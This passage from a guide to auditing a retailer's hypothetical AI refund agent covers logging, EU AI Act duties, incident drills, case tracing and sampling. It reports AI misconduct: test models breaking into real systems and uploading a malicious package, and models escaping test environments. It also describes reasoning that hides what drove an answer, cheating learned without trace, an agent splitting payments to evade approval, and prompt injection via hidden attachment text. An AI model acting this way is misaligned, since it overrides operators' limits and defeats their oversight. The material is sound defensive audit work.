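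But the method carries over fairly naturally to such an agent. The payment ledger records most of what the refund agent does to the outside world, and the mail system's log covers its emails. The retailer lacks a record of model traffic that the harness can't edit. A proxy would provide one and show which calls the model requested, including any the harness dropped. Storage shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since the researchers' ledger needed at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checked and took 2.78 times as they stored it.

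### Whether written reasoning explains an action

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some harnesses save it. Suppose the log for a refund contains the sentence "The photograph shows a crack, so the customer is entitled to a refund." The model produced this sentence before the payment, but it may not be the reason for the payment.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports an experiment on whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models questions with a hint about the answer, then looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old now, and the percentages don't apply to current ones, but the experiment shows that reasoning can look complete and still omit what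 changed the answer.

Reasoning can still be a useful lead. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), a model that cheated on programming tasks often stated its plan openly in its reasoning, and a monitor that read the reasoning caught more cheating than one that saw only the actions. When the researchers trained the model not to write such things, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A damaging statement in the reasoning is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the agent behaved properly.

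The log may also contain text that the model did not write. In Dai and colleagues' test with invented sentences, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 runs when asked only what had happened. Some providers return a summary of the reasoning instead of the original, so auditors should find out which one the log contains.

Auditors can test a suspected cause by changing it. If they think a hidden line in an attachment caused a refund, they can run the same ticket many times on the test copy, with and without the line. A large difference in how often the agent pays shows that the line can influence the decision. This is better evidence than the agent's explanation, although it doesn't prove that the line caused the payment in September.

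### The AI Act and the logging standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically log events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its launch and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period.

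If a retailer rents an agent from a supplier, each may hold part of the record, so the contract should state who keeps which part. These duties take effect with the other rules for high-risk systems, in December 2027 for most listed uses. The hypothetical refund agent is probably not high-risk, so its retailer can choose how long to keep its logs, within the limits of other laws.

Two technical standards will supply more detail, but neither was final in the latest information available. One is the international standard ISO/IEC 24970. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as a set of common capabilities and requirements, with an information model for logging events in AI systems. National bodies voted on a draft from November 2025 to February 2026, according to its cover page (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, 2025). *Two standards,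 one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached the final draft stage by June 2026.

The European draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to the international standard and relates it to the AI Act. The table of contents in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists choosing which events to log, storage and retention, log protection and privacy. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), says the public enquiry runs from 28 May to 27 July 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk rules apply.

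Companies will gain a legal benefit from following a published standard only once it is listed in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard. They are then presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only a standard on quality management had been published as a harmonised standard for high-risk systems. There is no harmonised standard for logging yet, so a supplier can't accurately claim to be "certified to the AI Act's logging standard".

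The *Agent Audit Trail* format has less official standing because it is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF's page for Sharif's March version lists it as an individual draft, with no sign that a working group had adopted it. The August version expires on 19 February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it. The format's fields are a useful checklist, but the draft's legal guidance is unreliable. It gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk logging duty and attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12. It also says ISO/IEC 24970 covers lifecycle processes and prEN 18229-1 covers transparency, when both are about logging.

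Other drafts compete with it. The IETF draft *AGTP-LOG* (2026) has the platform that operates the log sign the entries, so the agent can't forge them. An auditor would still need to know whether the same company runs both the platform and the agent. Another IETF draft proposes linking records of the user's intent, the delegation, the authorization and the action. Linking them would help most when several organisations each hold one part.

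### How long to keep logs, and what to keep out of them

Investigators want long retention because intrusions often come to light late. The thief behind the Drift attack had access to Salesloft's source code from March, but Cloudflare didn't learn that it was affected until 23 August. Logs kept for 90 days would have gone back only to 25 May. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't allow a company to keep personal data longer than its purpose requires, and a full log of the refund agent's work contains customers' names, complaints and bank statements.

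A retailer can reduce the conflict by splitting the record in two. The log contains identifiers, times, amounts, authority and results, and the retailer might keep it for a year or more. Ticket text, attachments and reasoning go into a separate store, which fewer people can read and which the retailer deletes sooner. Each log entry contains a hash of the stored text, so auditors can later confirm nobody changed it.

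Sharif's draft goes further and bans raw inputs and outputs from the log, on the grounds that nobody can reverse a hash. But short values can be guessed. A refund of up to €200 has only 20,000 possible amounts in whole cents, and anyone who knows the other arguments can try them all almost instantly. The harness can prevent this by adding a secret random value before hashing, but auditors then need access to that value.

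Deleting one customer's data from a hash chain changes the entry's hash, which breaks the link to the next entry. Sharif's solution is to replace the deleted entry with a tombstone that keeps the original hash, so the chain still connects. However, someone could use a tombstone to remove an embarrassing entry. They could also edit the stated reason for the deletion without breaking the chain, because the next entry contains the hash of the original, not of the tombstone. Auditors should therefore match every tombstone with a deletion request. Alternatively, the retailer can encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and delete the key on request, which leaves the chain unchanged.

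Nobody needs passwords or keys in a log, but some harnesses record complete requests, including the token that authorises them. If the refund agent's harness did this, anyone who could read the log could use a token until it expired, up to 60 minutes later. If the log contained the permanent key, anyone who could read the log would have all the access the key gives. Customers also paste secrets into tickets, as Cloudflare found.

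Auditors search the log, its backups and the separate text store for strings that match known key formats. They also use the test copy to submit a ticket containing a fake key, then check where the key turns up. The harness should remove secrets before it writes an entry, since removing them later breaks the chain and doesn't help if somebody has already copied the file. If auditors find a real key, the retailer has to replace it, not just delete the line.

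### Testing the log in both directions

The test begins with actions that the auditors know took place, because they caused them.

1. On the test copy, carry out a list of known actions and write down their times outside the system. Include awkward cases: a refused refund, a payment that fails after the processor accepts it, several tool calls in one reply, and a harness stopped halfway through a call.
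2. Find each action in the log and check every field against the auditors' notes.
3. Start from the log entries and look for each effect in the payment, order and mail systems.
4. Verify the hash chain and signatures, then change one character in a copy of the log and run the check again. If it still passes, the checking program doesn't work.
5. Using the harness's own account, try to edit and delete a test entry.
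6. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the live records for the audit period, starting from the independent records because the auditors have no notes of their own.

For matched entries, the auditors also compare the amounts and recipient accounts, since an entry for €80 is false if the payment was €180.

### September's refunds

In the constructed example, the refund agent's log has 4,180 refunds for September, but the payment processor lists 4,192. The auditors match the two records by order, amount and time, and check late requests against the ledger's October entries.

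| | Paid, according to the processor | No payment at the processor |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent log | 4,176 | 4 |
| Not in the agent log | 16 | Unknown |

The totals differ by only 12, which understates the problem because the errors partly cancel out. If the log had contained 16 refunds that were never paid, the totals would have been identical. A random sample of 50 payments from the processor's list would also have had a better than 80% chance of missing all 16 unlogged ones. A computer can match all the entries, so there is little reason to sample.

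The auditors immediately give the retailer the order numbers for the four logged refunds that have no payments, because those customers may still be waiting for money that the agent told them was on its way.

All 310 large refunds have log entries, and the 16 unlogged payments were all below €200, so they don't affect the verdict on approvals. But if the agent made even one of the 16, the log doesn't contain every refund the agent paid. Because the agent and the nightly batch job share a key, the auditors have to trace the 16 individually before they can reach a verdict on completeness.

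## Incident response: testing whether the agent can be stopped and the event explained

The auditors found September's 16 unlogged payments after the month had ended. If the refund agent starts making wrong payments, the retailer needs to notice within minutes, stop the agent and work out what it did. Auditors test this by staging such an event and timing the response.

Ordinary incident response plans don't suit agents well. Nextgov's *3 priorities for federal CISOs in the agentic era* (2026) explains that organisations built their plans around human behaviour, such as clicking a malicious link or making an unauthorized change. When an agent misreads its instructions, there may be no intruder to lock out. The harmful calls come from the usual machine with a valid credential, so an alarm for strange logins won't go off. Disabling the account stops the useful work along with the harm, and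 the agent may keep acting while people discuss what to do.

Few organisations seem to have practised responding to an AI incident. ISACA found that 71% had not run an AI incident response exercise (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). In *Thought for the week* (2026), the data lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh says that many organisations have well-tested plans for ransomware and stolen data, but not many have updated them for AI.

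Official guidance is still incomplete. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced Internal Report 8621, which covers a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. The report's list of future work includes revising NIST's general guide to incident response, improving monitoring and evidence collection, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. For now, a retailer has to settle those responsibilities by contract. Auditors can check whether the contract with the model's provider specifies who preserves the provider's records after an incident and how quickly the retailer can get them.

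### Control incidents and near-misses

The most useful definitions come from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, the US National Security Agency and CISA published in October 2026. It uses the term "super intelligence (SI) agents", but its definition covers any AI system that can take in information and act on its own towards a specified goal. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for AI (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

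A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and they exist to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

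Prompt injection falls outside the definition because the attacker's text counts as an instruction.

| Event | Classification |
|---|---|
| A customer asks for €300, and the agent pays €150 twice to avoid the approval step, though nobody suggested it | Control incident |
| The agent requests the same two payments, but the payment system happens to be offline | Near-miss |
| Hidden text in an attachment tells the agent to pay €150 twice, and it does | Cybersecurity incident, caused by prompt injection |
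| A developer sets the automatic limit to €500 by mistake, and the agent pays €300 under that limit | Configuration error |

An event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. NIST, NSA and CISA describe an AI system as the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. For example, an agent that breaks into another company's server without instructions causes both.

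The manager who receives the first alert usually can't tell an injection from an uninstructed action, but the first step either way is to stop the agent. The difference matters when the retailer plans the repair. After an injection, staff search other tickets and the agent's memory for the hostile text. If the action was uninstructed, there is no such text to remove, and every other agent with the same model and instructions might do the same thing.

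Some official wording makes this distinction less clear. NSA's press release on the guidance (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". That description could include prompt injection and could exclude an incident that harmed nobody. An organisation should write one definition into its plan, because its count of incidents will depend on it.

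### Turning the ten practices into tests

The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it says the practices may also apply to deployers. NSA encourages all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices. Some details don't suit a retailer. For example, the guidance warns about agents copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), but the retailer rents its model and has no weights to copy.

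Most of the ten practices do suit a deployer once auditors turn them into tests, as in this table.

| Practice | A test for a deployer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Press the stop button while the test copy is paying refunds | Time of the last refund in the payment system's log |
| 2. Readiness of staff | Report a fictional problem through the public contact form | Time until the message reached someone who could stop the agent |
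| 3. Monitoring | Make the test copy pay far more refunds than usual | The alert, with its time and recipient |
| 4. Secure monitors | Cut off the monitor's data, and try to change an alert with the agent's credential | An alert about the missing data, and a refused change |
| 5. Evidence | Ask for everything the agent read and did in one numbered run | Saved context, memory, configuration and log entries |
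| 6. Shutdown | Revoke the agent's credentials and keep making a harmless call | The first refused call |
| 7. Containment before restart | Ask to restart the agent before anyone has found the cause | A refusal, or an approval that names the remaining risk |
| 8. Affected parties | Ask for a list of the customers affected | The list, compared with the payment ledger |
| 9. Government | Give the legal team the facts of the drill | A dated decision on whom to notify, and by when |
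| 10. Public information | Ask who may publish an account, and on what grounds | The written procedure |

The tenth practice matters least for one shop's refund agent, although other companies that use the same harness might benefit from hearing about a flaw in it.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend written criteria for rating the severity of both incidents and near-misses. Auditors can test whether staff use the criteria by taking a few calls that the payment system refused in September and asking whether anyone recorded and investigated them. If nobody did, the retailer may have had near-misses without knowing it.

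The first practice includes a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios and makes some of those responses automatic. For the refund agent, one rule might pause the harness after ten refunds in ten minutes. September's average was about one refund every ten minutes, so the rule would rarely interrupt ordinary work, though a surge in complaints about a faulty kettle could trigger it.

### When the real limits differ from the declared ones

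Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows how badly a test can go wrong. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

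The network limit that the testers relied on did not exist, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned and said they had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which don't include a separate incident that UK government testers reported.

Whether these four cases were control incidents is debatable. The testers had asked for hacking, so the models were partly following instructions, but nobody had asked for attacks on real organisations. The definition includes implicit limits on the task, and the cases qualify if those attacks exceeded them. The misconfiguration doesn't rule the cases out, because NIST, NSA and CISA list exploiting a human configuration error among their examples.

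Such cases may be common. OpenAI, Google and Meta have also said that their models escaped from test environments, and Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or thousands of such escapes may have occurred over the summer. Those numbers are guesses, but the researchers can't rule them out. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in these environments, because there is too much data for people to read.

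Auditors should apply the lesson first to their own test copy, the environment they use for injection tests and drills. One wrong address in its settings could cause it to pay or email real customers. Before each drill, auditors try to connect from the test copy to the live payment and mail systems and to a web server of their own. Every attempt should fail. A network diagram or a note in the system prompt that this is a test cannot replace these connection tests.

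### The drill

Many organisations begin with a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through a fictional incident. A good example is Synergetic Solutions' *The Edits Nobody Approved* (2026), in which unidentified AI agents have changed a site belonging to a client of a small web agency. Some reports turn out to be wrong, as happens in real incidents, and participants must respond with the staff, tools and plans they have today. An exercise like this can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to stop the agent, but auditors also need a live drill to find out how long a token keeps working.

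At the hypothetical retailer, the auditors run the drill on the test copy, with a test payment system. They make the harness request two refunds a minute, each for €200, that no customer asked for. The staff on duty don't know about the drill, but one senior manager does, so that nobody calls the police. The auditors time the response from the moment the alert arrives.

| Minute | Step | What happens | Where the time comes from |
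|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Detect | An alert about the number of refunds reaches the manager on duty | Alert system |
| 2 | Decide | She finds no tickets for the latest refunds and orders a stop | Incident record |
| 4 | Stop runs | An engineer pauses the harness, and the last run stops | Payment system |
| 6 | Revoke credentials | The engineer revokes the agent's key | Authorization server |
| 10 | Preserve | The team copies the memory, saved contexts, configuration and agent log, and calculates their hashes | Evidence store |
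| 47 | Confirm revocation | The payment system refuses the agent's token for the first time | Payment system |
| 90 | Reconstruct | The team produces a list of wrong refunds and what the agent had read | Dated list |
| 120 | Undo | Staff reverse the payments and remove bad memory entries | Payment ledger and memory history |
| 150 | Notify | Staff send the customer notices to test mailboxes and record which authorities to tell | Mail log and decision record |
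| Next day | Approve restart | A named manager approves the restart after a repeat of the original test | Signed approval |

Auditors take each time from the system that carried out the step, because people under pressure misremember times. They report the following intervals separately:

- from the first wrong action to the alert
- from the alert to the decision
- from the decision to the end of the last run
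- from the alert to the first refusal of every credential
- from the alert to a complete list of the people affected
- from the alert to the first notice

A single total response time wouldn't show where the delay was. If staff took 40 minutes to find someone with authority to stop the agent, a better stop button wouldn't help. The retailer should therefore let the person on duty stop the agent without approval. A drill on a weekday afternoon is also weak evidence of how staff would respond on a Sunday night, so auditors should repeat it at an inconvenient time.

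On the live system, staff might hesitate to revoke a key that the nightly batch job also uses. In slides for a NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends drawing up a decision tree before any incident, showing what staff can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. The auditors ask the manager to decide what to do about the batch job during the drill, even though the test copy doesn't run it.

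Pausing the harness is better than ending its process, which may erase the agent's working memory. But if money is leaving and the pause fails, staff should end the process and accept that evidence may be lost. CISA faced a similar choice when some of its credentials and code became public. According to ExecutiveGov, its first steps included removing the public copy from view and preserving another for the investigation.

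A sudden stop can also leave refund requests unanswered, and the harness might repeat them after the restart. The team should look up every unfinished request in the payment ledger before the agent runs again.

### What the 47 minutes could cost

Stopping the runs took four minutes, but the agent's current token remained valid for 47 minutes after the alert. The token had a 60-minute lifetime and was 13 minutes old when the alert arrived, and it kept working even though the engineer had revoked the key.

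The auditors calculate the exposure by multiplying the time by the number of refunds per minute and the amount of each refund:

47 minutes × 2 refunds per minute × €200 = €18,800

At the drill's rate, somebody holding the token could have paid out €18,800 after the alert. The agent could have paid out only €1,600 of that, in the first four minutes, before it was paused. Only a second program or a thief with a copy of the token could have paid out the other €17,200. The retailer can't rule that out during an incident, because it doesn't yet know the cause.

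The retailer could also lose more than €18,800. Each minute between the first wrong refund and the alert adds €400. A thief might send more than two requests a minute, and September's five unapproved payments showed that the payment system accepts refunds above €200 without a grant. The token's age was also partly luck. Someone with the permanent key could have obtained a new token just before minute 6 and used it until minute 66, for an exposure of €26,400.

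The retailer could shorten its tokens' lifetime to five minutes. With the key revoked at minute 6, the last token would expire by minute 11, and the exposure would fall to €4,400. Blocking the agent at the payment system at minute 6 would reduce the exposure further, to €2,400, but the block must not also stop the batch job.

### Reconstructing the event when logs are missing

During the reconstruction, the response team lists the false refunds using only the retailer's records. The auditors caused those refunds, so they have a complete list to check the team's against. They count the refunds that the team missed or wrongly included. A team that takes two hours and finds every false refund has done better than one that writes a confident account in an hour but misses a quarter of them.

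Auditors should then repeat the exercise without the agent log. The team can usually reconstruct the agent's actions from the other systems' records, but it may not be able to tell which text led to which payment, or whether the harness blocked an earlier attempt.

Nian and colleagues count recovery as one of three kinds of mechanism for auditing agents, along with inspection before deployment and control during a run. Investigators can combine evidence that survives in several systems, but they can't recreate evidence that nobody captured. In controlled experiments, the researchers used a technique called implicit execution tracing to recover some information about responsibility when ordinary logs were missing. The technique is meant for systems in which several agents write parts of one text. As each agent writes, the software slightly shifts its word choice according to a secret key.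 Someone with the keys can later use these patterns in the finished text to estimate which agent wrote each passage.

The organisation has to install this tracing before the incident. The tracing identifies who wrote a passage, but not who approved a payment. For example, it could help a company find which of five agents put a false claim in a report. The hypothetical retailer has only one agent and would gain more from a proxy that records all traffic with the model.

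Investigators who use an AI model to read the evidence may find that the provider's safety filter blocks it, because logs of an attack can look like an attack. Auditors can check for this by giving the team's usual model some of the drill's hostile tickets. A readiness questionnaire from SANS, a security training organisation, asks what a company would do if its model provider refused to process the evidence in the middle of an incident. The questionnaire also asks whether the company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could say only that it had found no sign of tampering.

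### The people outside

The person who discovers an incident may not work for the organisation. When CISA leaked its own credentials, a security researcher alerted the agency through a reporter, according to HSToday's *Lessons from CISA's Recent Cyber Incident*. For the refund agent, the first warning might be an email from a customer who received someone else's order details. If the agent reads that inbox, the warning might not reach a person, so the auditors should send their fictional report through the same channel that customers use.

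In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the October guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. One of the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend is to coordinate with affected parties, and another is to provide channels through which third parties can report incidents and send information. But the criticism has merit, because the guidance is voluntary and is written mainly for the organisation whose agent caused the harm. A company whose server an agent has broken into can't use the guidance to demand the agent's logs.

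Such a company needs its own plan. The SANS questionnaire asks whether an organisation's plan covers a breach of its systems by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation would owe its customers. Auditors can ask the retailer the same question. A sensible request to the supplier would include the times of the agent's actions, the addresses it used, the data it read and a promise to preserve the logs.

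When a wrong action can't be undone, notifying the people affected is the main remedy. For example, taking a malicious package off a public repository doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries published advice on such notices in September 2026, according to SecureWorld's *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Crisis Comms*. They wrote it for service providers, but much of it suits a retailer too. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, organisations should share confirmed facts early, state what they know and don't know, and put a time on every update. In the drill, auditors compare each sentence of the draft notice with the evidence available when staff wrote it. Staff often write "No customer data was affected" when they know only that they haven't found any affected data yet.

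### Reporting duties

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or probably did. The Act also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident.

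| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. An engineer who rewrites the system prompt on the first evening without keeping the old one could therefore break the law while trying to help. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

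These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the refund agent in this example probably isn't. Its wrong refunds would mostly cost the retailer money. But if it emailed one customer's address to another, that would be a personal data breach under the GDPR. The retailer would have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless it was unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk was high, the retailer would also have to tell the affected customers. Contracts with insurers and payment processors may set shorter deadlines.

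Auditors test whether the legal team knows the organisation's notification duties by giving it three versions of the drill: one with only wrong payments, one with a leaked address and one in which the agent belongs to a supplier. For each version, the team writes down whom it would notify, by when and under which rule. The deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, so the incident record has to show who learned what and when.

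### Approving the restart

The agent should be easy to stop and harder to restart. NIST, NSA and CISA make it a separate practice to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. Johnson reports that they also want executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart, after being told the risks. For the refund agent, the head of customer service could approve the restart, as long as the people who built the agent can't approve it on their own.

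The approval should record the cause, the change that removes it and the result of a repeat test. Auditors check that the repeat test used the original conditions, including the agent's memory. If a hostile ticket caused the incident and the agent saved a summary of the ticket in memory, the agent could pass a test with an empty memory and still fail in live use.

If the team can't find the cause, the retailer could restart the agent with permission to draft refunds but not to pay them, and have staff make the payments. This is slower, but the retailer can see whether the agent proposes the same wrong refunds again.

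## Tracing cases across all the records

The separate reviews of the constructed refund agent found a key it shares with a nightly batch job, customer text that no filter checks for instructions, five large refunds without a valid approval, and 16 payments missing from the agent log. Auditors follow individual cases through all the records to find out how such faults are connected. A case is one refund and its ticket, approval, log entries, payment and email.

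### One refund, from ticket to bank

To trace the €249 refund that the agent paid on 14 September, for example, the auditors start with the customer's ticket and move from one record to the next using an identifier that both contain.

| Link | Identifier | What the auditors compare | If the identifier is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket to order system | Order 50917 | Whether the ticket's author placed the order | They search by name and may pick another order |
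| Ticket to saved context | Ticket 88213 | What the customer wrote and what the model read | They can't tell which text led to the refund |
| Agent log to approval record | Grant g-2093 | Order, amount and time of approval | An approval for a similar refund may look like this one |
| Agent log to authorization server | Token fingerprint 5e1b… | The token's permissions, expiry time and parent key | They can't tell which credential paid |
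| Agent log to payment ledger | Correlation identifier rf-7c41e9 | Amount, and the card that received the money | Two equal refunds on one order look the same |
| Payment ledger to bank | Payment p-66120 | Whether the bank sent the money | The bank statement may give only a daily total |
| Agent log to mail system | Message identifier | The amount in the email and the amount paid | They search by address and time |

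The auditors use the identifier to find the next record, but they find faults by comparing what the records contain. Some faults are visible only across several records. Suppose a member of staff had already refunded this order on 12 September. The agent's token would still be valid, the manager's approval would match the payment, and the log entry would be accurate. The auditors would discover the double refund by looking up the order number in the whole ledger, including the refunds that staff paid.

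If an identifier is missing, auditors can often match records by order, amount and time. They should count these cases separately, because a resemblance between two records is weaker evidence than a shared identifier. During an incident, the response team can use the same links to list affected customers quickly.

### From an effect back to a person

Auditors trace a complaint backwards from the payment. If a cardholder asks why €249 arrived, the auditors go from the payment number to the correlation identifier, then to the agent's run, the ticket and the customer who opened it. They also need the name of the manager who approved the payment, which they find by following the grant.

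*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes finding the agent that caused an outcome from finding the person or organisation that authorised it. An investigation can succeed at one and fail at the other. The cause may be unclear because the record has gaps, because the decisive step is hard to spot even in a complete record, or because many reasonable actions combined to do harm and no single step was decisive. Better logging helps with gaps, but it can't identify a decisive step if there wasn't one. It may be unclear who gave authorisation because several people share a credential, because an agent serves many users without recording which one each task was for, or because nobody linked the agent's identity to an owner.

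Sub-agents add links to the chain. Suppose the retailer adds a sub-agent to write and send emails, and a customer receives someone else's address. The auditors work backwards as follows.

1. The mail system's log gives the message identifier and the sub-agent's credential.
2. The sub-agent's log gives the task number under which it sent that message.
3. The main agent's log gives the run that handed over the task, with the text and data it passed on.
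4. The run gives the ticket, and the ticket gives the customer whose request began the work.

If the main agent hadn't recorded the task number, the trace would stop at the sub-agent. Nian and colleagues describe this kind of gap in a case where one agent delegates to another, which uses third-party software to fetch sensitive data. The log records which agent made the call but not which one started the task.

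To prevent this, *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, records the whole chain of callers and names the agent that chose the action separately from the one that carried it out. It also records the authority left at the end of the chain. If *A*₀ is what the original person may do and *A*₁ to *A*ₖ are what each agent may do, the remaining authority is

*A* = *A*₀ ∩ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₖ

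where ∩ means "what both allow". If the main agent may email only the ticket's author, the sub-agent may do no more than that for this task, even if its credential can email anyone. An email to a stranger would exceed its authority even though the mail system accepted it.

An organisation can use an existing format for these links. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points to PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard that includes the relation "acted on behalf of". An auditor can rebuild the delegation chain by following that relation from the last agent back to the first person.

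Proving the chain of handovers to a sceptic is harder. *HDP* (2026) proposes a token that names the person and what they authorised. Each agent adds a signed entry to the token, so anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier could check the whole chain. But every agent would have to sign, which an organisation can't always enforce when its agents come from different suppliers. *AI Identity* (2026) also concludes that no protocol can yet prove which person authorised a particular action after three or four handovers, and that the technical proposals it reviewed are not ready for production. For now, auditors will mostly have to join ordinary logs.

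Some actions have no individual request behind them. *Artificial Id* (2026) discusses agents that choose their own next task under a standing delegation. Auditors can trace such an action only to the delegation, so they need to know who gave it, when, and whether it covered the action. The retailer's batch job raises the same issue because its payments trace back to a nightly schedule and the employee who set it up, not to a ticket.

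### When to check every case and when to sample

When a program can answer a question by comparing fields, auditors should use it to check every case. A computer can check in seconds whether each of September's 4,192 payments has a log entry, or whether each large refund has an earlier approval for the same amount. Auditors sample cases when a person has to judge the evidence, such as whether a photograph shows a crack or whether an email promised more than the agent paid. They should also read every case that the program couldn't match.

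The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, lets auditors accept some uncertainty after weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the consequences of error. When a program can answer the question, examining all the data usually costs too little to justify a sample.

Checking every item on a list won't reveal items missing from it, so auditors need to start from the right list. An older PCAOB text gives the example of receivables, the money that customers owe a company. Confirming the receivables in the books can't reveal any that the books omit. Likewise, if the retailer's auditors traced all 4,180 refunds in the agent log to the ledger, they would find the four that the processor never paid but miss all 16 unlogged payments.

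### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose auditors choose *n* cases at random and find no faults. If the true share of faulty cases is *p*, the chance that one random case is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest fault rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence, they set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

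If the true rate were higher than this, at least 95% of such samples would contain a fault.

| Random cases, none faulty | Highest fault rate at 95% confidence | Chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost zero |

The last column is 0.99ⁿ, so a sample of 60 would more often than not miss a fault that affects one refund in a hundred. The limit for the 60 injection trials was about 6% because that interval was two-sided and allowed for error in both directions, whereas here the auditors only want an upper limit. If one of the 60 cases is faulty, the upper limit rises from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

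Auditors also need a rule for cases they can't trace. Under the sampling standard of Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), if auditors can't test a selected item by any suitable method, they must count it as a failure of the control. A payment with no surviving approval log would count as a failure, although auditors still couldn't judge the payment itself. If auditors dropped such cases, an organisation could improve its result by losing records.

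The formula works only for random samples. Auditors often prefer to pick suspicious cases, such as the largest refunds or repeat claims by the same customer, and this is a good way to find faults. But a clean result for the 60 largest refunds gives no upper limit on faults among the rest. At the retailer, that sample would have missed all 16 unlogged payments, because they were below €200. Similarly, six faults among 60 suspicious cases don't mean that 10% of all refunds are faulty. An earlier version of the PCAOB standard requires every item to have a chance of being selected, and recommends a method that can draw from the whole period. Auditors can take one random sample and one risk-based sample, as long as they report the results separately.

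A change to the model or system prompt divides the audit period in two, because results for one version may not apply to the next. Suppose a developer edited the refund agent's prompt on 28 September. A random sample of 60 refunds from the whole month would include only about six from the last three days. Six clean cases are compatible with a fault rate of up to 39%, so the auditors would know very little about the new prompt. To get the 4.9% limit for both versions, they would need 60 random cases from each. For a control that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as a limit enforced by the payment system, they can use one sample from the whole month.

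### What caused the 16 unlogged payments

Because the key is shared, the auditors also need the batch job's list of refunds and the authorization server's log of which machine obtained each token to find out who made the 16 payments.

Thirteen of the payments match the batch job's list by order and amount. All 13 took place at night, when the agent had no run in progress, and within an hour of a token request from the batch job's machine. The batch job made them, so they didn't belong in the agent log.

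The other three were duplicates. In each case, the ledger has two payments of the same amount on the same order, about 30 seconds apart, but the agent log has only one. The batch job had no valid token at those times. According to the saved configuration, the harness retries a call if the payment system doesn't reply within 30 seconds. The first call had succeeded, but the confirmation came too late. The harness repeated the call with a new correlation identifier, so the payment system treated it as a new refund. The harness logged only the call that received a reply. The same thing happens when the auditors delay a reply on the test copy.

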